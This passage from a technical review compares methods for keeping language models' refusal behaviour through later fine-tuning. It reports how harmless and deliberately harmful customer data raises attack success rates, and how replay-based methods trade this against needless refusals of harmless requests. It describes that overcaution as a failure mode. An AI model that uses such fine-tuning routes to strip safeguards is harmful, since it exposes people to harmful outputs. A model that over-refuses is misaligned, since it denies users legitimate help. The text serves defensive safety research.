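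Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety behaviour to the refusals themselves. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless requests accounted for about 1 per cent. A model learned a fixed refusal within roughly 100 training steps, about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests that it was memorising a phrase more than learning a reason to refuse. After the harmless fine-tuning, models that had learned to explain what was wrong with each request were safer than those with fixed refusals, but they still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test requests. In one of the three models, the rate of harmful answers rose by more percentage points than it had with fixed refusals.

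The two views are therefore compatible, because a network can learn something as shallow as a stock phrase and still forget it through the same weight changes that make it forget any other task.

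## Which methods preserve safety behaviour through later updates?

If models forget safety behaviour much as they forget other tasks, continual learning methods may help to preserve it. *Unforgotten Safety* tested six such methods, treating safety training as the first task and training on a customer's data as the second. Most of the methods, including EWC, come from research on small image benchmarks.

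### Safety first, then a customer's task

The study imagines a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company chooses the training method but does not control the data. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a pretrained model on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
2. Fine-tune it with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks.
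3. Measure performance on the new task and the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests.

Most of the tests used LLaMA2-7B, with some on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

Two of the methods compare the model with its earlier self during training. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced Dark Experience Replay for small image networks. Ordinary replay stores old examples with their correct answers. Dark Experience Replay stores them with the output scores the network gave, one for every possible answer. For a picture of a 2, these scores might show that the network also found it slightly similar to a 3, which the label alone would not record. Later training penalises changes in the scores:

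loss = error on new data + λ × average of ‖current scores − stored scores‖²

The second term uses only the stored examples. In the safety version, these are harmful requests paired with refusals, scored by the model as it was just after safety training. The mathematics update used 250 of them, equal to 5 per cent of the new data.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, introduced the other method, which keeps a network's answers to the new task's pictures close to the old network's. *Unforgotten Safety* compares the activity h in the model's last hidden layer instead:

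loss = error on new data + β × average of ‖h(current model) − h(safe model)‖²

Here both terms use the customer's data. During a mathematics update, the penalty keeps the model's internal response to mathematics problems stable, in the hope that this will also stabilise its response to harmful requests. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that new data can be a poor sample of the old task.

### One update

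These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, in per cent, when the customer's data contained nothing harmful. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the score on the new task:

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
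| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

MagMax combines the weights of the models from both stages after training. A-GEM uses stored examples to correct any training step that would increase the error on them. Refresh Learning adds a short unlearning step to ordinary replay.

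All three methods that store safety examples kept the attack success rate below 2 per cent. Compared with plain fine-tuning, Dark Experience Replay lowered the mathematics score by 2.8 points, or about a ninth, and Learning without Forgetting lowered it by 4.4. EWC lowered it by only one point, but the model still complied with almost half of the harmful requests. On code, EWC protected safety better, but the model's score was less than half of what it was with plain fine-tuning.

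The large effect of mathematics is surprising, because Cao and colleagues found that mathematics problems did little harm to most released chat models. Cao and colleagues trained on fewer examples, which may partly explain the difference. The models in *Unforgotten Safety* had also learned to refuse only from the researchers' own 10,000 examples, and this may be easier to undo than a developer's safety training.

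### Does the old ranking hold?

Buzzega and colleagues tested four of these methods on small benchmarks, using an online version of EWC. The last three columns show their final average accuracies, in per cent, with 200 stored examples for the methods that use them:

| Method | Attack success rate after mathematics | Split CIFAR-10, task unknown | Split Tiny ImageNet, task known | Permuted MNIST |
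|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66.0 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 40.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 75.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 19.6 | 15.9 | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 66.4 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 61.9 | 40.2 | 81.7 |

Dark Experience Replay is the best of these methods in every column, so a developer who picked it from the small benchmarks would have chosen well. The others are harder to predict. Learning without Forgetting protected safety far better than EWC after the mathematics update, although Buzzega and colleagues had found it worse on average. Van de Ven and Tolias had found it better than EWC on split MNIST but worse on permuted MNIST. The safety result therefore agrees with split MNIST, where the old and new inputs resemble each other more.

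A-GEM did no better than using no remedy on split CIFAR-10, which would have been a reason to reject it. Refusing may be simple enough that even weak protection preserves it. But the weakness reappeared when a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, and the attack success rate after mathematics training rose to 16.6 per cent with A-GEM.

### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Customers may include harmful examples by accident or on purpose. *Unforgotten Safety* tested this by replacing part of the mathematics data with harmful requests and harmful answers. The next table also includes Lisa, an existing safety method that alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

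| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Dark Experience Replay | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 55.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 59.9 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Learning without Forgetting fails abruptly between 10 and 20 per cent harmful data. Its penalty uses the customer's own data, so it has no separate set of refusals to counter the harmful answers. The failure might begin earlier, because the main results give identical attack success rates, to the decimal, for clean data and 10 per cent harmful data on all three tasks. That would be an odd coincidence and may be a copying error.

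The methods that replay safety examples made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. With 10 per cent harmful data, the model refused 14.4 per cent of these requests after the mathematics update with Dark Experience Replay and 18.0 per cent with Lisa, compared with 3.0 per cent with Learning without Forgetting and 1.3 per cent with plain fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay stored only harmful requests with refusals, so the replayed examples gave the model no practice in recognising when to help.

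Dark Experience Replay also did best on the other two models when the new task was mathematics. Its attack success rate was 7.1 per cent on Mistral-7B and 4.0 per cent on Gemma-2B, with little or no loss in mathematics performance. Learning without Forgetting had rates of 12.5 and 11.1 per cent, and lowered Mistral's mathematics score by 13 points. All three models are small and fairly old by current standards. The researchers did the safety training themselves and updated each model only once afterwards.

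### Preserving the old model or making it safer

Dark Experience Replay keeps a model close to its earlier self, which is only desirable if the earlier model behaved well. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on released chat models by separating two ways of using the same 500 stored examples:

loss = error on new data + β × error on the stored answers + α × average squared change in the output scores

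With β = 1 and α = 0, this is ordinary replay, which trains the model on safe answers written in advance. With β = 0 and α = 1, it is Dark Experience Replay. The researchers fine-tuned the models on three tasks in a row. These are the averages over three task orders, in per cent:

| Model and method | Attack success rate | Needless refusals, easier test | Needless refusals, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
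| Mistral-7B, before the updates | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, before the updates | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

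Dark Experience Replay kept both models' behaviour close to where it started. Llama kept its low attack success rate and still refused most of the requests in the harder test. Mistral still complied with about half of the harmful requests. The same method had brought the attack success rate down to 0.5 per cent in *Unforgotten Safety* because the model there had just completed safety training.

Ordinary replay made Mistral much safer than it had ever been, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in the harder test. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed either change.

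Changing the mix of stored examples gives some control over this trade-off. In the main experiments, 70 per cent were harmful requests and 30 per cent were harmless. In tests on Mistral in two task orders with both penalties active, an even split reduced needless refusals on the harder test by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

### Choosing the safety examples

The choice of individual examples matters too, especially when there are few. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose behaviour-aware sampling. They sorted the examples in a safety dataset by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In a trial with 50 examples of each kind, refusals of harmful requests gave the greatest protection. They then sampled these refusals evenly across categories of harm, such as violence or fraud, and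 added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions.

These are the attack success rates of LLaMA 2 7B after training, in per cent:

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Behaviour-aware choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58 per cent. Careful selection helps most at 100 to 150 examples, but 250 random ones work better than 150 chosen ones. Where safety examples are easy to get, adding more may be simpler than choosing them well. But the model also refused more harmless requests as the number of examples grew, which is a reason to use fewer.

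The paper's abstract reports a 41 per cent reduction in harmfulness with 0.05 per cent additional data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000. The main experiments seem to have used the pretrained version of LLaMA 2, which has no safety training to forget, so the examples may have mainly taught the model to refuse rather than preserved an existing habit. But Pham and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, where 100 behaviour-aware examples gave a harmfulness score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.83 for random ones.

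### Several updates in a row

A method that works for one update may fail after five. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn and measured its safety after each one. Their score, out of 100, averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free its answers are from social bias:

| Method | Before | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
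|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With plain LoRA, the first update lowered the safety score by 13 points and the third lowered it by 18, so a developer who tested only the first would have underestimated the later damage. Mixing in safety examples slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got a much better result with a similar share of replay. The two studies used different safety examples and training settings, and only one counted truthfulness and bias.

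SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to estimate which directions of change in the LoRA weights would affect safety most, and removes most of the movement in those directions from each training step. It also penalises KL divergence from the previous model on the safety examples. The estimate uses Fisher information, as EWC does, but includes interactions between weights, which EWC ignores. After three updates, SafeAnchor had a safety score of 85.2, compared with 52.1 for EWC. This supports the suspicion that EWC fails in large models partly because it ignores those interactions, although SafeAnchor differs from it in other ways too.

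SafeAnchor also retests the model after each update, using 200 harmful requests that were not in the training data. If the model's refusal rate has fallen more than 5 per cent below the original rate, it gets 200 steps of repair training on safety examples and new data, and is then tested again. The repair was rarely necessary and added about 1.5 points to the final score. Neither the retest nor the safety score counts needless refusals, so a model that had become too cautious could pass.

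In another sequence, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three newer models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, averaged over the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
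| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Random selection of new data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

The last method needs no safety examples. It uses gradients to calculate how strongly each new example would change the weights, then trains only on the 20% of examples closest to the median. Examples with the strongest effect tended to have very short answers, unlike those the chat models normally give. Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit seems to come from training on less data. Gradient-based selection helped considerably more, but it increased computation by about half.

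EWC halved the attack success rate on one model and made little difference on the other two. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama's attack success rate was slightly higher with EWC (31.0 per cent) than with no remedy (27.8 per cent). O-LoRA worked well in these tests but was only 5 points better than plain LoRA in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Even among language models of similar size, the ranking of methods varies too much to replace testing.

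*SafeGene* (2026) instead handles repeated updates with a reusable add-on that restores safety after fine-tuning. The add-on changes the model again, so the repaired model needs the same tests.

### Testing an update

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who plans to fine-tune a model more than once:

1. **Record a baseline.** Test the original model before the first update and keep the results. Set limits in advance for harmful compliance, needless refusals and performance on the new task.
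2. **Rehearse the sequence.** Try the candidate methods on the model itself, over as many updates as the developer plans to make, in at least two orders and with several random seeds. If customers supply the data, include trials with 10, 20 and 30 per cent harmful examples.
3. **Test the finished model after every update.** Use the exact version that will go into service, including any merging or compression of its weights.
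4. **Measure both kinds of failure.** Use at least two sets of harmful requests, broken down by type of harm, and some requests reworded to get around refusals. Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, ordinary requests, and tests of earlier tasks. None of these should appear in the replayed data.
5. **Check the automatic judge.** Have people read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge considered safe.
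6. **Repair or go back.** If the model exceeds a limit, train it on more safety examples and repeat all the tests, or return to the previous version.

Step 3 should compare the updated model with the original model as well as the previous version. If each update is allowed to reduce the refusal rate by up to 5 per cent of its previous value, five updates could all pass and still leave the rate at 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, of its original value.

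An attack success rate of 6 per cent, measured with 240 requests, has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a small rise may be chance. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 independent requests with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

Testing after every update is necessary because safety can decline and then partly recover. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, the success rate of attacks on Mistral rose from 52 to 73 per cent over two updates, then fell to 58 per cent after the third.

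Small experiments can still shorten step 2. Replay does better than EWC in both the small benchmarks and the safety studies, so a developer could start with ordinary replay, Dark Experience Replay and a combination of the two. A smaller model from the same family can help narrow down the learning rate, the penalty strength and the number of stored examples. During training, KL divergence can show that a model has moved unusually far.

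Measuring internal activity can make the less safe of two models look safer, so it is a poor substitute for testing the models' answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in Mistral's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which other researchers have linked to refusal. After Dark Experience Replay, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.98, where 1 means no change, but the model complied with 47 per cent of harmful requests. After ordinary replay, the similarity was 0.72, and the model complied with 1 per cent.
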